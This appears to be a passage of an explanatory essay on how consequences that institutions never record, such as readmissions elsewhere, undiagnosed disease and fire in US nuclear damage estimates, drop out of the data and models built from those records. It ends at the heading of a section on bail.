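# How effects an institution never measured become invisible to models trained on its records

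## What it means for a record to leave an effect out

Hospitals, courts, armies and welfare offices record only part of what happens in their cases. A hospital records when a patient comes back to it, but may record nothing if the patient dies at home. These gaps have become a problem for machine learning because developers train models (programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules) on institutional records and on ratings that people give under similar constraints.

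An *unmeasured effect* is a consequence that matters but has no entry in the record. A model trained on the record gets no direct signal about it. The model may get an indirect signal if something else in the data happens to rise and fall with the effect, but this isn't guaranteed. Historians of quantification and statisticians have each worked on parts of this problem, as have researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

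### From event to evaluation

Several steps lie between an event and the evaluation of a finished model. The *event* is what happens in the world, such as a discharged patient relapsing. *Measurement* is the procedure that turns the event into a value, such as a clerk matching the patient's number against earlier admissions. The *record* is what the institution writes down about its cases and their outcomes, and later supplies as data. A *dataset* is the part of the record that a developer prepares for training, usually with one column, the label, for the outcome to predict.

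Training then needs an *objective*, a quantity to increase or reduce, such as the number of wrongly predicted readmissions. If that quantity stands in for something people want but cannot measure directly, it is a *proxy objective*. *Behaviour* is what the trained model does, such as ranking patients or answering questions. *Evaluation* is the test used to judge the model, especially before release, and it often uses the same record as training. If the hospital never learned of the relapse, no later choice of algorithm will add it to the record.

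Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers instead collect *preference data*, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label marking the one a rater preferred. This label corresponds to the clerk's entry in the hospital. On these pairs they train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a rater picks one answer over another depends on the difference between their scores. Developers then train the language model further to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as one part of a longer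 process of refining a model, and describes reward models as proxies for the true objective.

### An invented hospital

In this invented example, a hospital's managers must choose between discharging patients early and discharging them late. The hospital's record includes readmissions to the hospital itself, but not deaths at home or admissions to other hospitals. The harms per 1,000 patients, also invented, are as follows.

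| Policy | Recorded harms | Unrecorded harms | All harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early discharge | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Late discharge | 100 | 10 | 110 |

An analyst who has only the recorded harms compares 80 under early discharge with 100 under late discharge and recommends early discharge. An analyst who could count every harm would compare 120 with 110 and recommend late discharge. The recommendations differ because early discharge causes 30 more unrecorded harms than late discharge, which outweighs its recorded advantage of 20. If the 50 unrecorded harms had been split evenly between the two policies, the totals would have been 105 and 125, and the first analyst would have chosen correctly despite missing all 50. Whether the omission changes the choice depends on how unevenly the unrecorded harms are split between the policies, which the analyst can't learn from the recorded counts.

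Some real models are trained on records that leave an effect out. Shao, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting 30-day readmission using DRG-based hospitalization data*, built one from the files of a single Shanghai hospital, where 13.0% of 62,106 admissions were followed by another within 30 days. They could not link their data to other hospitals, so a patient readmitted elsewhere was coded as 0, meaning no readmission. They acknowledge this and cite evidence that 10–30% of unplanned readmissions may happen at a different facility. Turbow, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Fragmented Readmissions and Electronic Information Sharing With Discharge Destination*, found a higher share among patients of Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people. After a first admission for a condition such as heart failure or pneumonia, 31.6% of 275,189 readmissions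 within 30 days were to a different hospital.

*Comparing hospital mortality* (2012) suggests that such gaps can fall unevenly, though this is harder to establish. It reports a death rate for hip-fracture patients of 3.6% when only deaths in hospital were counted, and about 8% on two measures that included deaths after discharge. Across 58 hospitals, those with longer average stays tended to have lower mortality on the two fuller measures, with rank correlations of −0.54 and −0.35. The in-hospital measure showed almost no relation (−0.02). This does not establish that short stays caused deaths, since hospitals that discharge early may differ in other ways. But an analyst with only the in-hospital deaths would have had no reason to investigate.

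### Four kinds of absence

A record most plainly leaves an effect out when its form has no field for it. The invented hospital has nowhere to enter a death at home, much as American estimates of nuclear damage long had no place for fire. In *The Limits of Data*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) takes an example from the scholars Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star. The International Classification of Diseases, the worldwide system for coding causes of death, has separate categories for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair and a commode. For falls in the natural world it has only "cliff" and "other fall", so nobody can tell from the codes how many people fell out of trees. A free-text box is of limited help. Nguyen can type notes about a student into the grading system, but decision-makers usually receive averages without the notes.

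In other records the field exists, but nobody fills it in, and whoever uses the data reads the blank as zero. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, could measure the result because UK Biobank, a large British research study, tested every participant's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. Among participants with blood values in the diabetes range, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. The researchers trained some models on recorded diagnoses, which count all these people as healthy, and others on the blood values. Each model selected the tenth of undiagnosed people it ranked as most worth testing, and the models trained on diagnoses found 23–29% fewer real cases than those trained on blood values.

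Some of those blanks are defensible. A doctor may decide that a borderline value needs no diagnosis, and among people with blood values in the anaemia range who still had no recorded diagnosis at a later check, only 26% still had values in that range. A blank is harder to defend when the missing entry is a death. *Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased* (2024) followed seriously ill patients of primary-care clinics and found that 19% of those who died were still not marked as dead an average of a year and a half later. The scheduling software treated these patients as alive, and the health system kept contacting some of them.

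An institution may also record an effect accurately, but only for cases that an earlier decision let through. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. Researchers call these outcomes *selective labels*. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that use electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) to look for signs of a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm this condition with an invasive test that only some patients undergo. The researchers scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5. Three models trained on tested patients scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients, but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, worse than guessing. The scores for the two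 groups are based on different outcomes. Untested patients have no confirmed diagnosis, so the researchers had to use serious heart events over the next 30 days, an imperfect sign of missed disease.

A model that had learned nothing useful would score about 0.5, so the lower scores need an explanation. Schubert and colleagues trace them to the decision to test. A patient with a reassuring ECG gets the invasive test only when something else, such as the symptoms, alarms a doctor. Among tested patients, a reassuring ECG therefore becomes a sign of disease that ECGs don't show, and the model learns to treat it as one. In their simulation, this hidden disease is equally common at every ECG reading before patients are selected for testing. Under the strictest version of their testing rule, the odds of hidden disease among tested patients with the most reassuring reading work out to about six times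 the odds among all patients with that reading. At the most alarming reading, selection leaves the odds unchanged.

The fourth kind of omission is a convenient substitute, perhaps the easiest to overlook because the column has no blanks. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicts homelessness in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its label is the use of homelessness services, which leaves out people who sleep in their cars or on a friend's couch. The substitute is reasonable there, since the large majority of the county's homeless people use a shelter or similar service at some point, particularly in winter. In a warmer place, it would miss more of them. Nguyen met researchers with a worse substitute, who were building an AI to make "good art" and measured it by hours of engagement on Netflix. They offered to switch if Nguyen could show them a large dataset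 with a better measure. They had a point, since developers often have no alternative to a proxy, as *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) concedes.

One dataset can have more than one of these absences. The Shanghai files use readmission to the same hospital as a substitute for readmission anywhere, so a patient with no recorded readmission there is counted as not readmitted, even if another hospital admitted them.

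Leaving an effect out of a record is different from random error. Measurement theory, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents it, separates reliability, which concerns how much repeated measurements vary, from validity, which concerns how well the procedure captures the concept. If clerks at the invented hospital overlook one readmission in ten, at random, under both policies, the record shows about 72 and 90 instead of 80 and 100. The policies keep the same ranking, and a larger sample makes both figures more stable. But a larger sample still omits the deaths at home, and it makes the analyst more confident in the wrong ranking. Random error can also do harm. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites work in which labels with unsystematic errors still produced a systematically biased model. Measuring the same thing more carefully remedies random error, but it will not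 find an effect nobody was measuring.

### Why institutions count what they count

Hospital records leave out some deaths partly because outside data costs money. *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) compared the records of two American health systems with a federal file of deaths. Among patients the two systems shared, 19,691 deaths appeared in at least one source and only 209 in all three. A fifth appeared in the federal file alone. Faulty matching of names may account for some of the disagreement. A hospital can buy outside data to fill the gap, but a subscription to the restricted federal file costs about $3,000 at the start and $7,000 a year per user, and the cheaper national index is open only to research.

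What a record leaves out also depends on the institution's mission. *Development and Validation of a High‐Quality Composite Real‐World Mortality Endpoint* (2018) points out that health records belong to the hospital or practice that keeps them and serve its work. Patients who move away or enter a hospice therefore tend to go missing from them. This loss affects some groups of patients more than others. *Investigating Primary Care Indications to Improve the Quality of Electronic Health Record Data* (2025) matched hospital files to the Massachusetts death registry and found that the hospital system had no record of the death for 25.6% of the dead patients who had a primary-care doctor and 42.9% of those who had none.

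Other pressures come from outside the institution. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, describes how the US Army Corps of Engineers came to count costs and benefits by rule. From 1936 the law required a flood-control project to show benefits greater than its costs. Electricity companies and railroads, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, attacked the Corps's figures before Congress, and the engineers could no longer rely on their own judgement. The Corps then quarrelled with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over who should build a dam on the Kings River in California. The two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. After more than a decade of open fighting, uniform methods looked like the only way to avoid another such dispute. Porter calls quantification "a technology of distance" because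 people who neither know nor trust one another can check a number.

Building on Porter's work, Nguyen concludes more generally that people who collect data must strip out whatever depends on context so that strangers can understand it. A university can send an employer a letter grade that is easy to understand and average with other grades, which is not true of a page of comments written for one student. The wider the audience, the more context has to be removed. When Congress grew worried about favouritism in federal arts funding, it imposed ticket sales as the measure, which anyone can understand but which reveal little about art. Algorithms have the same limitation because developers can only train a model to predict what large datasets contain. They can easily train one to predict which students will graduate quickly, but not which will become wiser or more curious, because no large dataset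 records that.

Nguyen presents these limits as intrinsic to data, which seems right for curiosity or beauty but less so for the hospital. State registries routinely count deaths at home. The hospital leaves them out because tracking them costs money and falls outside its job, and more funding or a link to another office could change that.

Nguyen does not want institutions to give up standard measures. Anyone with a breathalyser can apply a legal limit of 0.08% blood alcohol and get about the same result, even though some people are impaired below it and others are not impaired above it. Public metrics are a powerful tool against bias and corruption, whereas trusting local experts can let corruption in. *The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, a largely sympathetic published reply, adds that some sorting of people into categories is necessary. Researchers also relied on standard measures to find most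 of these gaps in hospital records. Jeong and colleagues needed the same blood test for everyone, and the missing deaths in Massachusetts were discovered because the state keeps its own list.

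## How fire was left out of American nuclear damage estimates

For more than half a century, American nuclear war planners estimated what each weapon would destroy by its blast and left out fire damage. They did so even though an American bomb had burned Hiroshima and the officials who surveyed the ruins had described the fire damage in detail. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden used declassified documents and interviews to explain how fire stayed out of the calculations. A summary of the book from CISAC, Eden's research centre at Stanford, describes the outcome as a "self-reinforcing fallacy" in which the organizations involved concentrated on what they did well and left out what they did badly.

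### The size of the omission

A nuclear explosion sends out a wave of compressed air that crushes and topples buildings. Engineers measure its strength as *overpressure*, the pressure above normal air pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). The explosion also gives off intense light and heat, which can set fire to paper, wood and furnishings well beyond the area where buildings collapse. If enough fires start at once, they can merge into a mass fire, or *firestorm*. Hot air rises over the whole area, and the wind rushing in to replace it drives flames through the streets.

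Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton bomb, about 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) presents the example with a collection of declassified documents. At Pentagon City, a shopping and office complex less than a mile away, the overpressure would be 36 psi, enough to cave in buildings. Within tens of minutes, a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles, a much larger area than the blast would wreck.

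Burr gives the radius of that fire as "3.5 or 6.4 miles", which does not fit the area. A radius of 3.5 miles gives an area of about 38 square miles, 4.6 miles gives 66, and 6.4 miles gives 129. *Brighter Than a Thousand Suns*, a blog post by Lefkowitz that quotes Eden's magazine article at length, has "3.5 to 4.6 miles", so Burr's 6.4 is almost certainly 4.6 with its digits reversed.

Burr reports Eden's "very conservative estimate" that firestorms double the damage that modern nuclear weapons do. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon office that sponsored research on weapons effects, went further and put the radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast damage. Area grows with the square of the radius, so fire would damage 4 to 25 times the area that blast does. Fire needs to reach only about 1.4 times as far as blast to double the area.

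The physicist Peter Zimmerman attacked the Pentagon example in a hostile review. Zimmerman (2005), in *Whole World on Fire*, took it for a 100-kiloton bomb exploding on the ground, and Eden (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, corrected him. Zimmerman apologised, but his reply, printed in Physics Today (2005), contains a better objection. Two explosions have comparable blast effects when their heights stand in the ratio

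h₁/h₂ = (W₁/W₂)^(1/3),

where W is the explosive power, or yield. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of 15 kilotons and exploded at about 1,800 feet. A bomb 20 times as powerful should explode about 2.7 times as high, at roughly 5,000 feet. At 1,500 feet it flattens a smaller area than it could, which makes the fire look larger by comparison.

In *Book Review on Fire*, Harold Brode (2005), a physicist who had studied blast for decades before he turned to fire, defended the lower height. He pointed out that such a burst would put about 140 psi on the Pentagon, which has several floors below ground. A planner who wanted to destroy that building might well choose it. But that makes the example a poor guide to how blast and fire compare over cities in general, and Zimmerman is right on this point. His own rule of thumb nevertheless supports Eden. It treats blast as predominant up to perhaps 100 kilotons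 and larger weapons as mainly incendiary, so a 300-kiloton bomb would be among those for which leaving out fire matters most.

### From precision bombing to vulnerability numbers

American air doctrine in the Second World War favoured precision bombing of particular installations that the enemy needed for war. Weick (2005), in *Whole World on Fire*, a favourable review by an organizational theorist, lists the influences that Eden finds behind this preference. Many people opposed bombing civilians, and the vogue for scientific management had drawn attention to the importance of industry. The air force had early experience of coastal defence, where the aim is to hit a ship, and the army had a long tradition of marksmanship. All this led analysts to focus on whether a bomb would knock down a given structure.

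Fire suited a different aim: burning out whole districts and breaking civilian morale. The United States did that too, most notoriously in Tokyo. But precision bombing had a slight early advantage, which grew as the air force adapted its planes, bombs, bombsights and training to it and to one another.

After the war, teams from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey examined Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Brode infers from their reports that they were told to measure blast damage. The surveyors complain in several places that fire had made this harder, because it was difficult to tell what the blast pressure had done to a burned-out building. They still documented the fire damage in detail.

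Air Force intelligence analysts soon turned such observations into a method called the *Vulnerability Number* system. In place by the early 1950s, it gave each kind of structure a number for its vulnerability to blast, which planners could use to estimate the damage from a weapon. Like the hospital models described earlier, it was a model fitted to past cases, although people did the fitting by hand.

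John G. Lewis, who planned nuclear tests for the Department of Defense until 1974, describes the fitting in *Book Review on Fire*, a set of letters in Physics Today about Eden's book. Researchers first used the damaged Japanese buildings to infer how powerful the two bombs had been. The same analyses led to a simplified model of how a critical part of a building responds to blast, which Lewis says analysts were still using to assess target damage in 2005. Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*, a catalogue of Eden's working papers, lists a 2004 paper by Gilbert Binninger on how the survey affected the development of VNTK, a later name for the system. Weick notes that when hydrogen bombs arrived, analysts mainly adjusted the existing numbers.

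Engineers took care to keep fire out of the nuclear tests that supplied new data. On 17 March 1953 they exploded a device called Annie at the Nevada Test Site, within range of a wooden house known as House No. 1. Photographs of the blast tearing it apart became famous. Burr, drawing on Eden's research, reports that the testers had made the house highly fire-resistant so that they could measure the blast better. Lewis confirms that this was general practice. Testers ran ignition experiments separately, "to avoid unwanted synergy". Most of the test structures were idealised models for checking theory and did not resemble Japanese buildings. Lewis calls these the "sterile-structures tests" and recalls that fire faded in importance as their results replaced the Japanese data.

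Fireproofing the house was a sensible experimental control. If the house had burned down after the blast, nobody could have told how much the pressure contributed to the damage. The problem was that planners used the results to predict damage to cities, which nobody would fireproof.

Fire was therefore left out of the damage estimates for two different reasons. Surveyors in Japan recorded the fires, but analysts omitted them from the model they built from the reports. At the Nevada tests, engineers prevented fires, so later analysts could not recover their effects from the test records. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 then ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere and, as Zimmerman points out, any chance of a large-scale experiment on blast and fire together.

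### The objections of 1960

Some people close to the planners expected fire from the beginning. In 1952 three analysts at RAND, then the Air Force's civilian research arm, concluded that if a five-megaton bomb were dropped on a city, a firestorm "must be expected" as far as four miles out. They briefed officials up to President Truman. Burr adds that even at RAND, the habit of thinking in terms of blast was strong.

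A 1957 briefing outline for Christian Herter, the under secretary of state, gave the energies needed to ignite fuels, wood and paper, yet it named blast as the "primary destruction agent" for buildings. For people, it listed "cover" as a protection against heat. In a mass fire of the kind Eden describes, anyone who took cover in a basement would face both heat and carbon monoxide.

The question became urgent in 1960, when President Eisenhower approved a Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff under the head of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bombing force. The staff wrote the first Single Integrated Operational Plan, for a massive strike on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Burr's documents contain three objections to the plan from senior officials, all made within two weeks.

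Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, told the head of the Strategic Air Command on 23 November that counting only blast had "perhaps increased unrealistically" the number of weapons the plan required. Two days later George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, told Eisenhower that the staff had neglected fallout, thermal radiation and the fires that radiation would cause. He also thought the staff demanded excessive damage, which led to "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". On 4 December Admiral Arleigh Burke, the chief of naval operations, wrote to his fellow admirals that "it is certain that there will be many firestorms" beyond the area of blast damage. He added that facilities in Hiroshima that never worked again would not have met the plan's standard for destruction.

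Burke had an interest in criticizing the plan, because he saw the new staff as an Air Force bid for power. The three objections also can't be counted as wholly independent, because Burr thinks that Burke or Kistiakowsky may have alerted Gates. But the planners could clearly have heard the point from officials at the highest level. Eisenhower said that Kistiakowsky's briefing "frightened the devil out of me". He left office in January 1961 without changing the plan.

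That June, the planning staff completed its own study of damage criteria, which the government has released only with heavy cuts. The staff noted that the spread of fire depends on many conditions, said it believed Nagasaki had not had a firestorm, and concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur". Eden rejects the claim about Nagasaki. She follows the physicist Theodore Postol, who describes the city as "Hiroshima in a fireplace" because it lies in a rising valley whose slopes acted like the walls of a hearth and drew the fire uphill. Even if the staff was right about Nagasaki, one of the only two cities ever attacked with nuclear weapons had burned in a firestorm. That might justify a wide range of estimates for fire damage, but it is hard to see how it justifies an estimate of zero.

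### Brode's model and its abandonment

Fire research continued outside targeting. The Nautilus Institute's catalogue includes the proceedings of meetings that civil defence officials held with their fire-research contractors in the 1960s and 1970s, with sessions on how fire spreads through cities and threatens shelters. This research did not give the targeting staff a fire estimate that it would use.

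Brode began working on the problem in the late 1970s at Pacific-Sierra Research. Earlier researchers had assumed that a mass fire depended on the weather and its surroundings. According to Weick, Brode's central idea was that such a fire largely creates its own environment, so outside conditions matter much less. In a 1983 report for the Defense Nuclear Agency, Brode and his colleague Richard Small argued that a nuclear explosion causes so many ignitions that a large fire rapidly follows. They wrote that, despite uncertainties about weather and civil defence, fire predictions could be "as reliable as corresponding blast damage predictions".

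They then had to make fire usable by planners who worked entirely with Vulnerability Numbers. Brode divided the causes of fire damage into three: ignition by thermal radiation; disruption by blast, as when a broken gas line catches fire; and spread, as when wind carries embers. He expressed the results in units much like those the blast analysts already used. One of his reports fits fire into the framework and nomenclature of the Vulnerability Numbers and works through 288 examples. Weick considers this choice skillful because it let planners add fire to their estimates without giving up a familiar routine.

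Brode's model reached higher levels of the targeting community than any earlier work on fire, but progress was slow. Zimmerman's reply to the letters cites passages from Eden's book in which officials wondered whether the difference in damage would justify the time and cost, and kept putting the decision off for more work. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, cancelled further research. He did not think that fire was predictable or that the plan needed it. "Fire is gravy," he told Eden. "Whatever you can get from fire just makes everything worse." Weick also mentions budget cuts, the rotation of officers to new posts and the fading Soviet threat, any of which could have stalled the project even if officials had thought well of fire research. The Pentagon apparently became more interested again in the late 1990s, though Burr notes that the documents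 remain classified. In 2006 Eden still said that the advocates of fire predictions had lost.

### How a gap in accuracy sustains itself

Eden's explanation is based on the *organizational frame*, her term for how an organization decides what counts as a problem or a solution. She adapted it from the sociologist Wiebe Bijker's work on the "technological frames" of communities of engineers. Eden (2006) explains in *Response to My Critics* that she moved the emphasis to organizations, whose histories and goals determine which experts they recruit.

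The frame reinforces itself. An air force whose mission is to destroy particular installations needs to know which structures will fall, so it hires structural engineers and pays for blast experiments. Its blast predictions improve, while its fire predictions stay poor because hardly anyone is working on them. Officials then compare the two, conclude that blast is predictable and fire is not, and spend the next budget on blast. With each round the gap widens, and the evidence appears to support the decision more strongly.

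The loop is hard to notice from inside because the officials' judgement was correct in a narrow sense, as the planning staff in 1961 could not predict fire as well as blast. Their mistake, if Eden is right, was to attribute this to fire itself rather than to the state of their research. Brode's career fits her account. He spent his first few decades refining the understanding of blast, largely because the military emphasised it. He agrees that targeting might have developed differently if fire had received the same effort early on, and recalls that civil engineers played a large part in the early methods while no comparable experts on fire were involved.

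Civil defence researchers did study fire, so it was not simply neglected, and a sceptic could take their meagre results as a sign that the problem was hard. Eden's answer is that the scale of the models mattered. The researchers who thought firestorms unpredictable used something like a percolation model, which follows a process as it passes from one small unit to the next. Brode and Postol analysed the burning region as a whole. In Eden's view, the small-scale models left out the physics that makes a mass fire regular. If so, more money for those models would not have closed the gap, and the loop must also include experts outside the military whose conclusions confirmed what the planners already believed.

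Eden compares the planners with the engineers behind civilian failures such as the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Zimmerman objects that those engineers quickly learned their lesson after one or two events, whereas the targeting agencies did not change for five decades. This difference helps explain why the loop lasted so long. Engineers have to revise their calculations when a bridge collapses, but nobody carried out the nuclear war plan, so planners never had to compare its blast-only forecasts with the actual damage.

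### Rival explanations

Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, proposes a moral explanation in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire* (2006). He suspects that planners found mass fire too horrible to contemplate, or feared that citizens who learned of it would oppose the build-up of nuclear weapons. Eden had considered both possibilities and found little sign of either. The officials she studied showed no special sensitivity about fire, and they did not expect the details of secret calculations to reach the public. Hughes quotes General Curtis LeMay, who directed the bombing of Japan, speaking cheerfully about a target "after we'd roasted it". Colley's remark doesn't sound like repugnance either. Eden allows that research on senior Air Force officers might reveal more moral concern than she found lower in the bureaucracy.

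Hughes also offers *momentum* as a broader replacement for Eden's concepts. Like a moving mass, an organization with a great deal of equipment, trained staff and settled procedure is hard to turn. Eden replies that the two of them are describing much the same thing, which seems fair. Momentum explains the persistence of the blast calculations well, but it explains less about the specific belief that fire was unpredictable, which the loop attributes to the organization's own spending.

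Eden says she argues vigorously against explaining the omission of fire by organizational interests. The magazine's one-sentence summary of Eden (2004), in *City on Fire*, nevertheless invites the more cynical explanation that the omission served the planners' interests, since it says that planners "were able to demand" a far larger arsenal than necessary. Zimmerman read the whole book as alleging a conspiracy, and instead attributed the omission to ordinary inertia among poorly paid people working under pressure. Eden denies alleging a conspiracy. Lewis and Brode, who would both probably have had to take part in one, say there was none.

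Their word counts for something, but people can protect an interest without conspiring, and one of Burr's documents is hard to reconcile with an account that leaves interests out. In a February 1957 letter, John Morse, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study that had questioned the habit of ignoring "bonus" effects. The study found that if planners counted all of a weapon's effects, they could achieve the destruction they wanted with smaller weapons. According to Morse, the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy. His letter gives fallout as an example of such effects and does not mention fire, though Burr thinks that fire fits the description. If Morse was right, someone in the Pentagon understood that fuller accounting would support smaller weapons and did not want that result. This single letter doesn't displace Eden's loop, but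 it suggests that interests sometimes helped to sustain it.

Part of Zimmerman's defence has the same difficulty. He writes that until the 1970s nuclear weapons were scarce and costly, so planners had to use each one as effectively as possible. Planners in that position had a strong reason to count fire, because it would have let them cover the same targets with fewer weapons.

According to Eden's reply, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson thought she had paid too little attention to presidents and their policies. Eden answers that presidential directives leave the military much freedom in the details of war planning, and that she found no evidence of White House influence on the decision to drop fire, which she dates to 1992. The events of 1960 give her some support, since the method of calculation survived even though a secretary of defense and a science adviser objected and the president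 was alarmed. But that administration had only weeks left in office, so it is unclear whether a determined president with several years left could have changed the method.

### Whether anyone can predict a firestorm

Gusterson's other criticism is more serious, because it concerns the physics. Many fire researchers disputed Brode's claims, and Gusterson thought Eden should have described the dispute without taking a side. He also suspected Brode had borrowed a computer program for simulating fluid flow and adjusted its "knobs" so it could be applied to conditions where nobody could check the results.

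Eden admits that she did not ask this question while writing the book. Her first inquiries suggested that people who calculate weapons effects rely less on such adjustments than people who design weapons, but that is at best a partial answer. She sided with Brode because he and Postol reasoned from simple physics, explained their choice of scale and got results that matched the historical evidence. She also concedes that the physical world may not work the way they think it does.

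Zimmerman adds that planners in the early Cold War had no reliable calculations of mass fire, and that none appeared until the 1980s. This is a good defence of the planners of 1950, and it is compatible with the loop, which would produce such a shortage. It is a much weaker defence of the decision in the 1990s, because Brode had supplied the calculations by then. According to a passage in Eden's book that Zimmerman cites, Brode thought planners could have included fire as early as 1948.

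The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that Congress requested, describes significant fires as an expected result of nuclear explosions, but treats their development as less certain than Brode did. Models of fire spread are limited, particularly for cities. A blast wave can put out flames that the explosion's heat started moments earlier, or leave smouldering rubble that later starts a larger fire, and researchers do not understand this interaction well. Past city fires may be poor guides, because building materials and safety standards have changed. Where there is less to burn, wind may drive the flames forward in a line without a firestorm forming.

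These findings are evidence against the claim that fire is generally as predictable as blast, but they do not support leaving fire out of damage estimates. The study also criticises existing models of weapons effects for relying on limited data and oversimplified physics.

The study is mainly about smoke and its effect on the climate, and it would be easy to mistake doubts about smoke for doubts about the area that burns. Its chapter on fire separates them with a formula for emissions:

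E = A × F × C × e.

Here A is the area burned per unit of time, F the mass of fuel on each unit of area, C the fraction of that fuel that burns, and e the mass of soot or another pollutant released per unit of fuel burned. The National Academies committee calls the values of e for soot highly uncertain. If the true value were twice the assumed one, a fire would produce twice the estimated soot but destroy the same buildings. Eden and her critics disagree about A.

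Fuel affects both whether fires merge and how much smoke they produce, and estimates of it vary widely even within one city. An earlier method used an assumed figure of 11,000 kilograms of burnable material per person everywhere. A later study of Washington, the setting of Eden's example, found between 3,200 and 37,900 kilograms per person, depending on land use. A single fire radius for the whole city is therefore an approximation, and a forecaster would do better to give a range.

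### The case for counting only assured damage

One of Colley's reasons for leaving out fire applies however well anyone can predict it. A planner who has to guarantee the destruction of a target should count only the damage that is sure to happen. If fire then does more, the target is still destroyed, and in Colley's words, "you don't need to particularly measure it". This reasoning is sound for a planner assigning weapons to a single target, because the blast estimate is a lower bound on the damage, and a lower bound is the cautious figure to use when the risk is doing too little damage.

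The same blast-only number is incautious when used to estimate deaths, because the danger is that the toll will exceed the forecast. In 1957 Gerard Smith, an adviser on atomic energy, told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, who had doubted that such strikes would be so destructive, that a successful attack would cause Russian casualties "in the tens of millions". Smith measured destruction by blast, and Burr observes that including fire would have raised the figure, so the estimate Dulles received was a minimum. Frankel, in a chapter from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, notes more generally that assessments have tended to underestimate the physical consequences of a nuclear conflict.

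A planner who cautiously counts only blast damage can assign more weapons than a target needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the planner wants a 90% chance of destroying a target and that one weapon has a 70% chance of doing so by blast. Two weapons that succeed or fail independently have a chance of 1 − 0.3², or 91%, so the planner assigns two. If fire raises the chance for a single weapon to 90%, one would have been enough, and the attack is twice as large as it needed to be. The forecast of deaths also becomes less accurate, because it leaves out the fires that the second weapon starts as well as those from the first.

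Gates had made this complaint about weapons requirements in 1960, and Eden concludes that the United States built far more warheads than its war plans needed. It is harder to tell how much of the excess came from ignoring fire, because the plan also demanded very severe damage, as Burke complained, and covered a list of targets whose length surprised Eisenhower. He wondered whether the Strategic Air Command might have "one wack" at each target instead of ten. Bakich, in *Whole World on Fire*, another review of the book, puts quotation marks around "needed", and the figure does depend on accepting the planners' goals.

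Planners could have kept the blast figure for assigning weapons to targets and given presidents a separate range for deaths, with fire included and its uncertainty stated. They would have needed at least a rough estimate of fire damage, and Colley had stopped the research meant to provide it.

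## How a missing outcome passes from records into a trained model

A blast-only damage estimate can fail because it lacks an *input*, a fact to base the prediction on, or because it lacks an *outcome*, an effect to predict. An analyst who does not know how thick a building's walls are lacks an input and will make a rough forecast of blast damage. An analyst who knows everything about the walls may forecast the blast damage exactly but still miss the fire that burns down the city, because the estimate leaves out fire damage. More information about the walls would not fix that. Both kinds of gap also occur in the data that developers use to train models, and they need different remedies.

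### Missing inputs and missing outcomes

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict readmission, but its files don't mention whether patients live alone. The model will be less accurate than it could be, because it gives two patients with similar files the same score even if one lives alone and the other has family to help. Its scores can still be right on average across patients with similar files.

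A missing input does more harm when someone uses the data to estimate what causes an outcome. If doctors keep frail patients longer and the records omit frailty, late discharge will seem to cause readmissions that were due to frailty. The hospital could fix this by recording frailty or by assigning discharge dates at random.

A missing outcome changes what the model predicts. Let R be the recorded harm that follows a discharge, U the unrecorded harm, and H = R + U the total. For a patient with file x, the hospital wants to know the expected total, which is

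E[H | x] = E[R | x] + E[U | x],

where E[· | x] means the average among patients with that file. The developer has only R to train on, so the model learns to estimate E[R | x]. More patients or a better algorithm will bring it closer to that quantity. The other term, E[U | x], plays no part in training.

The usual test can't detect the problem either. Developers hold back some of the records during training, then check the model's predictions against them. These records have the same columns as the rest, so the test again compares the predictions with R, and a model could score perfectly whether the unrecorded harm was zero or enormous.

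Jeong and colleagues used UK Biobank blood tests to check several anaemia models trained on different labels. The model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who already had blood values in the anaemia range, so a developer who selected for accuracy on later diagnoses would have chosen it. Later diagnoses partly reflect when a doctor noticed a problem. Of the participants whose diabetes was first recorded in the year after enrolment, 48% already had blood values in the diabetes range at enrolment.

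### Bail and the defendants judges jailed

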